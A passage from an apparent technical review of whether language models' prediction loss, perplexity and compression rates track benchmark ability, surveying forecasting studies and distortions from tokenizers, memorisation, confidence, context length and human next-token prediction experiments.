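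The result is still impressive because the models came from many organisations and differed in size, tokenizer and training data. Two had unusual architectures and fitted the line as well as the rest. But Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because those models had probably trained on some of the test questions. DeepSeek's coding models also consistently scored above the line, perhaps because their training data included material similar to the tests. A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score without a matching change in loss.

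### The shape of the relationship for code

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on newer coding models, using the same three Python benchmarks as Huang and colleagues, and found no clear correlation. They thought that completing Python programs was too narrow a test. They also noticed that base models often failed because of how they formatted their answers. On one benchmark, the scoring program could not extract any code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's responses.

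They therefore assembled a broader set of benchmarks, which included repairing programs, explaining them and predicting what they would do. They also briefly fine-tuned each model on up to 4,995 correctly formatted examples, stopping once no more than about 1% of its answers were empty. After this training, StarCoder2-3B gave only one empty response.

After this training, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if a reduction of 0.1 raised a score from 10% to 20%, another 0.1 would raise it to 40%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues saw a line because a short stretch of such a curve looks almost straight.

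The evidence for this exact shape is moderate, because Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well the two versions of the score fitted, and a score above 50% cannot double again. Their finding about formatting matters more for the broader claim, because a base model's benchmark score depends partly on whether it formats its answers as expected, and its loss on ordinary code hardly reflects this.

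### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers care about the link between loss and scores for a practical reason. A large training run is expensive, so they want to forecast its results from smaller ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe the usual method, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models. It has two steps:

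1. Train small models with different amounts of computation, fit a curve that relates computation to loss, and extend the curve to the planned model.
2. Fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, that relates loss to benchmark score, and use it to convert the forecast loss into a forecast score.

The loss in this method is often the negative log probability the model assigns to the benchmark's correct answers, because accuracy can be useless for comparing small models. For example, if the answer to a mathematics problem is five bytes long, one model might give it a probability of 0.001 and a better model 0.01. Both models' accuracy on the problem is about zero, but the loss falls from 10.0 bits to 6.6, or from 2.0 bits per byte to 1.3, so the improvement is visible long before accuracy starts to rise.

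A model's loss on the right answer is an imperfect guide to its multiple-choice accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 5% while that of a wrong answer rises from 2% to 8%, the loss falls by 2.3 bits, but the model still chooses the wrong answer.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the two-step method in a set of 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to the smaller runs and then forecast scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The two-step forecasts had average relative errors of 6.4% with an S-shaped second curve and 6.7% with a straight line. A single curve that related computation directly to the score had an error of 2.0%. (Elsewhere they report 4.7% for this direct method across twelve benchmarks, so its advantage may be smaller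 than the comparison suggests.)

The two-step method did worse even though loss and accuracy were closely related in these models, with S-shaped curves accounting for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted score where the curve relating the two is steep.

### Equal loss and the same training data

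Whether two models with the same loss have the same abilities is a separate question from whether anyone can forecast those abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss perform alike if they had the same training data, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among those that predict a model's loss on a task instead of its accuracy. The finding is less surprising if it relates one kind of loss to another.

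In 2026, Lourie and colleagues tested how closely loss tracks benchmark accuracy. They trained about 1,500 small models, with 4 million to 134 million parameters, on the same data. The models had a wide range of training settings and one of two designs, which differ in where the network rescales its activations. One design was much harder to train well, but on a set of easy science questions and several similar tests, models with equal loss had similar accuracy whichever design they used.

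In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from a single collection, Dolma-3. Some models were trained on each document once, others on the same documents many times, and a third group also on paraphrases of them. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss, all the models fell on one curve, so a given reduction in loss corresponded to the same gain in accuracy whether it came from new documents, repetition or paraphrases.

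Models this small score close to zero on harder benchmarks in mathematics, trivia and coding, so Qin and colleagues measured the bits per byte of correct answers instead. Those results also formed a single curve, but this is weaker evidence about ability because both axes show prediction scores. Both curves average several benchmarks, which can hide differences on individual ones.

Training data probably matters because it determines what a model can learn. Two models trained on the same text have the same facts and patterns available, and they may learn them in a similar order, from common to rare. Their loss then shows roughly how much each has learned. If one model is trained mostly on cookery and another mostly on chemistry, they can have the same loss on general web pages but very different knowledge.

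Krajewski and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained some models only on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of the mixture of web pages, code and mathematics they used for most of their models. The C4 models improved predictably on general questions but stayed at the level of random guessing on code and mathematics.

### Tasks with irregular trends

The most cited evidence against a reliable link comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for a straight-line relationship between score and a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fit closely. On the others, as the models improved at prediction, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or flat to show any trend.

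The text used to measure loss also affected which models looked better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a collection that includes code. When they measured loss on web pages, C4 and RedPajama models with the same loss did equally well on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss, probably because training on RedPajama had lowered loss on code without helping with HellaSwag's everyday scenes. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection appeared better.

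The trends also depended on small details of the benchmark and on the range of models tested. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them showed different trends there. For instance, scores on CommonsenseQA rose smoothly as loss fell in Magnusson and colleagues' results but changed direction in those of Gadre and colleagues, who had offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' models only because their losses were too similar, and a trend did appear in Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses covered a wider range. Some of the other irregular tasks might also have looked regular across a wider range of models, so 39% is not a fixed property of language models.

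The 39% figure is compatible with the finding about fixed training data. The figure measures how often scores follow a simple trend, while the finding concerns whether models with equal loss are equally able. Suppose every model scores 20% on a task until its loss falls below 3 bits per token, and every model below 3 bits scores 70%. Models with equal loss then always have equal scores, but someone who had tested only models above 3 bits could not have forecast the jump. Nicholas Lourie, the lead author of the 2025 analysis, also led the 2026 study, in which he and his colleagues accept that many tasks are unpredictable and still treat loss as a full guide to ability when the data is fixed.

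### Scores after fine-tuning

The evidence discussed so far comes mostly from base models tested without further training. Developers usually fine-tune a base model, training it further on examples of the tasks they want it to do. A base model with a slightly higher loss might learn more from fine-tuning than one with a lower loss.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that this can happen. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. Han and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in this setting. They recorded each model's loss, fine-tuned it on six sets of reasoning problems, among other tasks, and then tested it. The table gives the best of the values they tried:

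| Model design and size | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best weight decay for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the setting with the lowest loss did not give the best results after fine-tuning. In the group with 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609 nats per token. Weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both of those models did noticeably better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning.

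Higher weight decay seems to make a model's internal information easier to use. Han and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a text's sentiment and topic from the models' activations, and the probes were generally more accurate on models with higher weight decay. Such models may be easier to fine-tune because they already represent the useful distinctions. But Han and colleagues had at most ten models in each group, and they warn that for very large models or very long training, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh this effect.

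The training data was the same within each group, so these results look like counterexamples to the fixed-data finding. The timing of the tests could explain the difference:

| Study | Training data | When the models took the tests | Relationship between loss and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Different for each family of models | Before fine-tuning | Close to a straight line |
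| Xuyang and colleagues | Different for each family of models | After brief training in answer format | Close to a straight line for the logarithm of the score |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2026 | The same | Before fine-tuning | One trend for two designs |
| Qin and colleagues | One collection, sometimes repeated or paraphrased | Before fine-tuning | One curve for all models |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Several collections | Before fine-tuning | Simple trend on 39% of tasks |
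| Han and colleagues | The same within each group | After fine-tuning | Sometimes reversed between similar models |

Among models with the same training data, the reversals appear only in the study that fine-tuned its models. This is consistent with the idea that loss reflects what a base model can already do, while scores after fine-tuning also depend on how easily the model learns from fine-tuning. Researchers could test this directly by scoring the same models before and after fine-tuning and checking whether their order changed. Fine-tuning cannot explain the irregular trends in the 2025 analysis, because those models were not fine-tuned.

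Further training does not always weaken the relationship much. Xuyang and colleagues found a strong correlation after briefly training models in the answer format. Their models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the differences between them may have been too large for a little extra training to change their ranking. Han and colleagues compared models of the same size and design, whose ranking is much easier to change.

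### Forecasts that use more than the average

Two methods from 2026 try to recover the information about individual tokens that an average loss hides.

Patel and colleagues have a model read worked solutions to problems rather than solve the problems itself. They compare its probabilities with each token of the solution using ten measures, including whether the actual token was among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model was. They average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, which yields 80 statistics.

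They used these statistics to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They report rank correlations, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship. The last column converts these into how many pairs of models were ranked in the right order, using the same assumption as before.

| Basis for the ranking | Rank correlation with benchmark scores | Pairs in the right order |
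|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 | 62% |
| Weighted loss on worked solutions (rBridge, an earlier method) | 0.33 | 61% |
| One statistic | 0.54 | 69% |
| A learned combination of statistics | 0.81 | 81% |

Loss on web text did only a little better than guessing, which would put 50% of pairs in the right order. The test put loss at a disadvantage because all 18 models had gone through post-training, which changes a model's predictions of ordinary text. The result is therefore not comparable with the correlations Huang and colleagues found for base models. The learned combination also had an advantage over loss, because the researchers chose its weights using benchmark scores from other tasks.

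The poor result for rBridge suggests that measuring loss on more relevant text is not always enough. When Patel and colleagues limited their method to one statistic, it most often selected top-1 accuracy with extra weight on rare tokens. This supports the sceptics' argument that an average can hide the knowledge that matters.

The statistics also helped to compare training data, where ordinary loss is least reliable. Patel and colleagues took 25 collections of text and tried to predict which would produce the best billion-parameter models. With tiny models that needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation, their best statistic ranked more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do as well. The 85% figure may be slightly too high because it is the result for the best of many statistics.

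In a third experiment, they tried to forecast the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Forecasts from their statistics had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points on ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for the amount of computation. Their statistics gave the most accurate forecasts on five benchmarks, loss on three and computation on two.

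Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast benchmark scores. The network takes a model's scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. An S-shaped curve fitted to average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss, which a developer would have to forecast. The network also correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve.

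Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement to the history of scores and the flexibility of the network, and only about 10%, or about 0.16 points, to the separate token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the history of scores did not help. A model's earlier scores on a benchmark are evidently far more useful than its loss for forecasting its later scores on that benchmark.

### When the model with lower loss is the more able one

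Loss is most reliable for comparing models' benchmark performance when the models were trained on the same data and not fine-tuned, and when the loss is measured on text that resembles the task. Even then, a lower loss will make little visible difference to scores if all the models score close to zero or close to the maximum.

How reliably loss predicts which of two models will score higher also depends on the size of the gap between them. Suppose that models' scores scatter around a line by 3.1 points, as in Huang and colleagues' results, and that the scatter is random and bell-shaped. If the line predicts a gap of 10 points, the model with the lower loss will score higher about 99% of the time. If it predicts a gap of 1 point, this falls to about 59%. Developers often have to choose between models this close, so a correlation of −0.93 can be of little help to them.

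A correlation between loss and benchmark scores across many models also doesn't make loss a measure of one model's ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. But height would be nearly useless for predicting vocabulary among children of the same age. Similarly, increasing a language model's size or amount of training tends to both lower its loss and raise its scores. Huang and colleagues' general-purpose models ranged from about 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, which accounts for some of the strong correlation.

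A loss of 0.6 bits per character therefore does not by itself show whether a model can solve an equation or write a working program. Estimating a benchmark score from it requires results from other models, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those models resemble the one being evaluated. All these studies used models with public weights or models trained for the research, so the relationship remains untested on the most capable systems.

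The benchmarks test facts, common sense, reading, mathematics and code, but not whether a model can work out who wrote a text or what that person will do next. A strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that models with lower loss are better at modelling people.

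## What distorts a prediction score

Huang and colleagues tested their models on recent text and gave each model the same amount of context, among other precautions. Without such precautions, a comparison can easily rank two models in the wrong order, because a prediction score depends on much more than how well a model understands the text.

### Tokens of different lengths

Suppose two models with different tokenizers predict the same 1,000 bytes of text:

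| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Total surprise | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 250 | 2.0 bits | 4.0 | 500 bits | 0.50 |
| Second model | 200 | 2.4 bits | 5.3 | 480 bits | 0.48 |

The bias of perplexity against longer tokens makes the second model look worse, although it predicts the text better.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen-7B on Wikipedia articles from 2023. ChatGLM3-6B had the lower loss per token, at 2.70 bits against 2.75. But Qwen's tokenizer produced 8% fewer tokens, so Qwen-7B had the lower loss per byte, at 0.62 bits against 0.67.

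Bits per byte corrects this kind of reversal, but changing the tokenizer can still lower it without improving a model's answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo explain why by splitting the surprise at the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into two parts. The first measures how unlikely the model was to give any of the listed options, and the second measures how unlikely it was to choose the right one among them. Suppose a model gives the listed options a combined probability of 1/8, with half of that on the right one. The first part is then 3 bits and the second is 1 bit. If another tokenizer raised the combined probability to 1/2, with half of that still on the right option, the total would fall from 4 bits to 2, but the model would choose the same answer.

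Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both parts in 49 models from two collections built to compare tokenizers. They used four benchmarks and two ways of scoring the answers for each collection, which made 16 comparisons. In all 16, the first part accounted for most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers.

Bits per byte is also unsuitable for comparing languages. The usual encoding stores a Latin letter in one byte but typically uses three for a Khmer character. If the total surprise is 60 bits for both a 100-byte English sentence and its 250-byte Khmer translation, their scores are 0.60 and 0.24. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with 50 small models, five for each of ten languages, all trained on translations of the same material. Languages that took up more bytes got lower (better) scores, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between byte count and score.

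The remedy is to compare total surprise on translations of the same sentences, without dividing by length. In the same experiment, this total did not correlate significantly with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. But this comparison requires translated text, and a translator's choice of wording can make a sentence more or less predictable.

### Text that suits the model

CodeLlama-7B is a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers trained further on code. Li and colleagues used both to compress text from 2023. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, so lower is better:

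| Text | Llama-2-7B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.46% | 3.48% |
| Wikipedia | 7.54% | 9.37% |
| BBC news | 8.11% | 9.57% |
| Scientific papers | 9.09% | 9.89% |

CodeLlama's lead on code reflects a real skill, since it also solved 33.5% of the problems on a programming benchmark, while Llama-2 solved 12.8%. But anyone who tested the two models only on code would wrongly conclude that CodeLlama was better at predicting text in general. Familiarity with a type of text can also lower the loss without adding any useful skill, as when a model has learned a newspaper's house style or the licence notice at the top of many code files.

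Averaging over many kinds of text helps, but the result depends on which kinds the average includes. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* tests base models on 14 kinds of newly published text. In late 2026, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was second on the average and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B was third. Qwen was ahead on all five kinds of text from GitHub and all four from the paper repository arXiv. Mistral was ahead on the other five, which included news, Wikipedia, fan fiction and, by a negligible margin, biology papers. If GitHub and arXiv each counted as one kind, Mistral would be ahead of Qwen on the average.

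Kinds of text also differ in their entropy floors. Code has strict rules and repeats the same names, while a story can continue in many ways. The leading model, gemma-4-31B, compressed C++ programs to 3.1% of their size and fan fiction to 9.1%, but this does not show that it understands C++ three times as well as stories. A fair comparison therefore requires scoring different models on the same text and reporting each kind of text separately.

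### Text the model has already read

A model can predict a passage well because it has memorized the passage. Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, compressed *Alice in Wonderland* to 0.39 bits per character with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. News articles from December 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, took 0.75 bits per character.

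The comparison reflects both memorisation and a difference in the kind of text. But the difference in text probably makes the effect of memorisation look smaller, because models usually predict fiction less accurately than news. On Uncheatable Eval, for instance, gemma-4-31B compressed news to 7.5% of its original size and fan fiction to 9.1%.

Storing a book takes very little of a model's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) separates what a model retains about particular texts from what it has learned about the process that produces such texts, and measures both in bits. GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If encoding the roughly 151,000 characters of *Alice in Wonderland* would have taken 0.75 bits per character without memorisation, then memorisation saved about 54,000 bits, the capacity of about 15,000 of the model's 8 billion parameters.

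However, no model of this kind could store all its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model could hold about 250 billion bits. At its loss of about 2.7 bits per token, its 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about 3.8 trillion bits, so it could have stored at most about 7% of that total. Memorisation is therefore likely to matter most for texts that appear many times in the training data, such as classic novels and the writing of famous people. A low loss on Jane Austen's novels is weak evidence that a model has learned how Austen wrote, because it may have memorised the novels.

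The most direct remedy is to test models on text written after their training data ended. In an early test of this kind, *Mind the Gap* (2021), networks did up to 16% worse on articles published up to two years after that point. Li and colleagues followed the same 500 Wikipedia articles month by month from 2017 to 2023. Most of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA models dates from 2020 or earlier, and all three sizes tested did worse on the 2023 versions of the articles:

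| Model | Compressed size, 2017–2022 | Compressed size, 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.42% | 7.75% | 4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.41% | 6.98% | 9% |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.57% | 4.67% | 31% |

Gzip, which has no training data, did slightly better on the 2023 versions, so the articles had not become harder to compress. The larger models lost more, as expected if they had memorised more. The gap might be wider for entirely new articles, since much of the 2023 text probably already existed in 2020. LLaMA-65B also did 10% worse on news from 2023 and 14% worse on code, but no worse on scientific papers.

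Part of these gaps must come from changes in the world. A model with no information about events after 2020 will predict text about them less well, even if it has memorised nothing. LLaMA and Llama-2 predicted BBC news about equally well until early 2020, when LLaMA began to fall behind. Llama-2's performance stayed level until September 2022, when its training data ended. Testing on new text removes the advantage of memorisation but favours the model with the most recent training data. The fairest comparison is between models whose data ended at about the same time. Evaluators also have to replace the test text regularly, because developers will train later models on it.

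Huang and colleagues used a check that also works on older text. It averages the surprise of the 20% of tokens in a passage to which the model gave the lowest probability. A passage the model hasn't trained on nearly always contains some words that it gives low probability, so if the average surprise is low, the model has probably trained on the passage. The results led them to suspect that the Qwen models had trained on benchmark questions, but the check cannot prove that a model trained on a particular text.

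### Confidence and accuracy

One reason that loss and accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders is that the models differ in confidence. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two options:

| | Share right | Probability of the correct answer when right | Probability of the correct answer when wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.84 bits |
| Model B | 80% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.52 bits |

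Model A makes half as many mistakes as model B. But it assigns such low probabilities to its answers that even the right ones have a loss of 0.74 bits each, compared with 0.07 bits for model B. If model A gave the same answers but assigned 90% probability to its choice every time, its loss would fall to 0.47 bits, below model B's.

Overconfidence can raise a model's loss even as its accuracy improves. A model that chooses between two tokens, is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice 80% probability has an average loss of 0.72 bits. If further training makes it right 90% of the time but 99.9% confident, its average loss rises to 1.00 bit, because the loss on each mistake is now about 10 bits.

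Which measure matters depends on how people will use the model, so for questions with right answers, it is best to report both.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) tested how often loss and accuracy disagree. The researchers trained a transformer to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy after every 100 of its 5,000 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, much longer than those used in training, copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate (a positive correlation). The most accurate copy on these long strings was one of the most confident and had one of the worst losses.

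### A failure that barely changes the average

Veličković and colleagues also proved that a model can fail at a task while its average surprise stays close to zero. In their task, the model receives a string of bits and must copy it exactly. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, and it encodes the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness. Most methods in current use do.
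- It always outputs the symbol it considers most likely.
- It never gives any symbol a probability of exactly zero.
- For some endless string of bits, it correctly copies every opening stretch, however long, and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than a half.

For any positive margin, however small, there is then another string of every sufficiently large length that the model fails to copy, even though its average surprise on that string is below −log(1 − γ) plus the margin. If the model assigns probability 1 to every bit in the first string, γ is zero, and its average surprise on these other strings approaches zero as they get longer.

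The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If the input to such a transformer is long enough, changing a small enough fraction of its symbols hardly changes the output probabilities. Flipping one bit in a very long string changes only a tiny fraction of it, so the model goes on to produce the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, so it barely changes the average over such a long string.

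For example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each bit of the original string. If one bit out of 1,000 has changed, the loss is about 10 bits on the changed bit and 0.0014 bits on each of the others. The average loss is 0.011 bits per bit, a perplexity of 1.008. If the string has 100,000 bits and only one has changed, the average falls to 0.0015, almost the same as for a string that the model copies perfectly.

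Veličković and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small transformer and in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared a string of all zeros with a string of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, while the average surprise on the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a stop too early.

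The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how common they are or how long they must be for a particular model. It depends almost entirely on averaging, so it is an extreme case of how an average loss can hide rare knowledge by diluting it. When one error spoils the result, as in copying a password, the remedy is to check whether the whole output is right.

### Long documents

Averaging also makes it hard to tell whether a model uses information from far back in a document, such as a key mentioned on page 3 of a novel, because few words depend on it. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama-2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity on long texts comparable to that of models built for much longer inputs. Among the long-context models, lower perplexity did not go with better scores on most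 tests of answering questions about long texts or summarising them.

Fang and colleagues proposed LongPPL as a remedy in 2025. It compares a model's predictions with a long and a short context and gives more weight to tokens whose prediction depends on the long one. This can make it less suitable for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare ways of writing out short chains of reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with the quantity of interest, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

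The way an evaluator divides a long document also affects the score. The simplest method cuts it into separate chunks, but then the first words of every chunk have almost no context. A sliding window avoids this by moving forward a little at a time and scoring only the newest tokens. Li and colleagues used windows of 2,048 tokens and scored the last 512, which took about four times as much computation. Their results for Wikipedia articles from 2023 were:

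| Model | Chunks of 2,048 tokens | Chunks of 4,096 tokens | Sliding window of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.54% | 7.41% | 7.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.64% | 7.51% | 7.39% |

Llama-2 scores better than Mistral in every column, but comparing Mistral's sliding-window result with Llama-2's short-chunk result would make Mistral look better.

### Repetitive text

Researchers also use perplexity to judge text that a model has written, by measuring how well a second model predicts it. This assumes that fluent text is predictable. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested this assumption on models that they had pushed to write about a chosen subject. One model, pushed to write about carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." After a few repetitions, every word is easy to predict, so the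 perplexity is low although the text is useless. Other models wrote original, fluent descriptions that had higher perplexity because their wording was less predictable.

Across 48 combinations of models and methods, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency as rated by another language model, whose ratings largely agreed with people's. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings. This ratio can detect repetition, but it cannot replace a judgement of quality, because a list of random words without repeats would get a perfect score. Macocco and colleagues still think perplexity may be suitable for comparing models.

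### Whether the decisive words make the difference

A model may also assign a higher probability to the correct sentence for the wrong reason. "Katherine can't help herself" is grammatical, and "Katherine can't help himself" is not. The sentences differ only in their last word, so if a model assigns the first a higher probability, one would expect that word to account for the difference.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, check this by measuring perplexity token by token. They give a model two prompts, each containing both sentences, with labels that are correct in one prompt and swapped in the other. They then match up the tokens, find how much each one's perplexity differs between the prompts, and calculate

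share explained = sum of differences at the decisive words ÷ sum of differences at all words

For example, if the differences add up to 10 and the decisive words contribute 4, the share is 40%. The share is the same whether the decisive words favour the right sentence or the wrong one. A second measure includes the direction and compares the decisive words with a typical token.

Prins and colleagues tested four base models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. In a trial with lists of nonsense words, the one real word accounted for most of the score difference, as it should. On ambiguous or unambiguous sentences, the decisive words sometimes accounted for the whole difference. On the tests of pronouns and of which nouns can perform an action, they accounted for at most half of it by the second measure. This share was also unrelated to accuracy, so a model could consistently choose the right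 sentence even when other words accounted for most of the difference.

Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected ones. The evidence for this is moderate, because a decisive word can also affect the scores of the words after it. After an unexpected "himself", for example, a good predictor might predict that the sentence will continue and so give the full stop a lower probability. The difference in scores would then appear at the full stop even though "himself" caused it. The method shows where two scores differ, but finding out why requires an experiment that changes the text or the model's activations.

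### What to report with a prediction score

A careful report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison. For two imaginary models, it might read:

> Base model X has a loss of 0.60 bits per byte on 5 million characters of English news published in November 2026. Base model Y has a loss of 0.63 on the same articles. The training data for both models ended in June 2026. Both used a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, with the last 512 scored at each step.

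Small samples of text give noisy scores. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between compression of web pages and benchmark scores strengthened until the sample reached about 3 million characters. A report that covers several kinds of text should give a score for each as well as the average. If the text contains questions with right answers, the report should also give the accuracy on those questions.

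To support a claim that a model has a particular kind of knowledge, a researcher needs a more specific score. For example, to test whether a model knows a certain writer, a researcher could report its loss on that writer's messages with the writer's earlier messages in the context, with a similar writer's messages, and with neither. Remeli and colleagues did something similar with posts on X.

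## Where prediction and ability come apart

Even when an evaluator takes all these precautions, the system that predicts better may be the less capable one. The clearest example is the comparison between language models and people.

### Guessing the next letter

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured how well people predict text. A player guessed the next character of an unfamiliar passage, which could be any of 26 letters or a space, then learned the right answer and moved on to the next. In one passage of 129 characters, the player guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways.

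In another version, the player keeps guessing until they get the letter right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. When the player had read the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

These counts limit what the entropy of English can be. Suppose an ideal player's first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. In the least predictable case, every letter is an 80–20 choice, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. In the most predictable case, 60% of letters are certain and the other 40% are even choices between two letters, which gives an average of 0.4 bits. Shannon applied this reasoning to the real counts and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later put it at 1.1 bits or less.

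The game does not measure a person's own loss, because, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, it asks for the best guess and not for a probability. A player whose first guess is usually right might be 60% sure of it or 99% sure. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, had people bet on the next letter instead, at odds of 27 for 1. If a player spreads all their money over the letters and puts a fraction *p* of it on the one that comes next, the bet multiplies their money by 27*p*. Averaged over many letters,

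log₂(growth in money per letter) = log₂ 27 − loss

A player who bets equally on every letter breaks even and has a prediction loss of 4.75 bits per letter. If a player's money typically grows eightfold with each letter, the prediction loss is 1.75 bits per letter.

Mahoney thought that predicting text as well as a person does was equivalent to solving artificial intelligence. If that were right, a program that matched people at predicting text should also match them at most other things.

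### People against small language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that used language-model tokens. In the first, 60 people read random web pages one token at a time and made 18,530 guesses at the next token.

| Predictor | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, average | 29% |
| Seven people with about five hours of practice | 26% to 32% |
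| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every one of the 60 people.

The second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated them from comparisons. The 54 participants read up to 120 tokens of a web page and then saw two candidates for the next token: the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

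These answers show how likely a person thinks each token *x* is relative to the true token *y*. Adding up these ratios over the whole vocabulary, including *y* itself, gives the person's probability for the true token:

*P*(*y*) = 1 ÷ Σ (how many times as likely *x* is as *y*)

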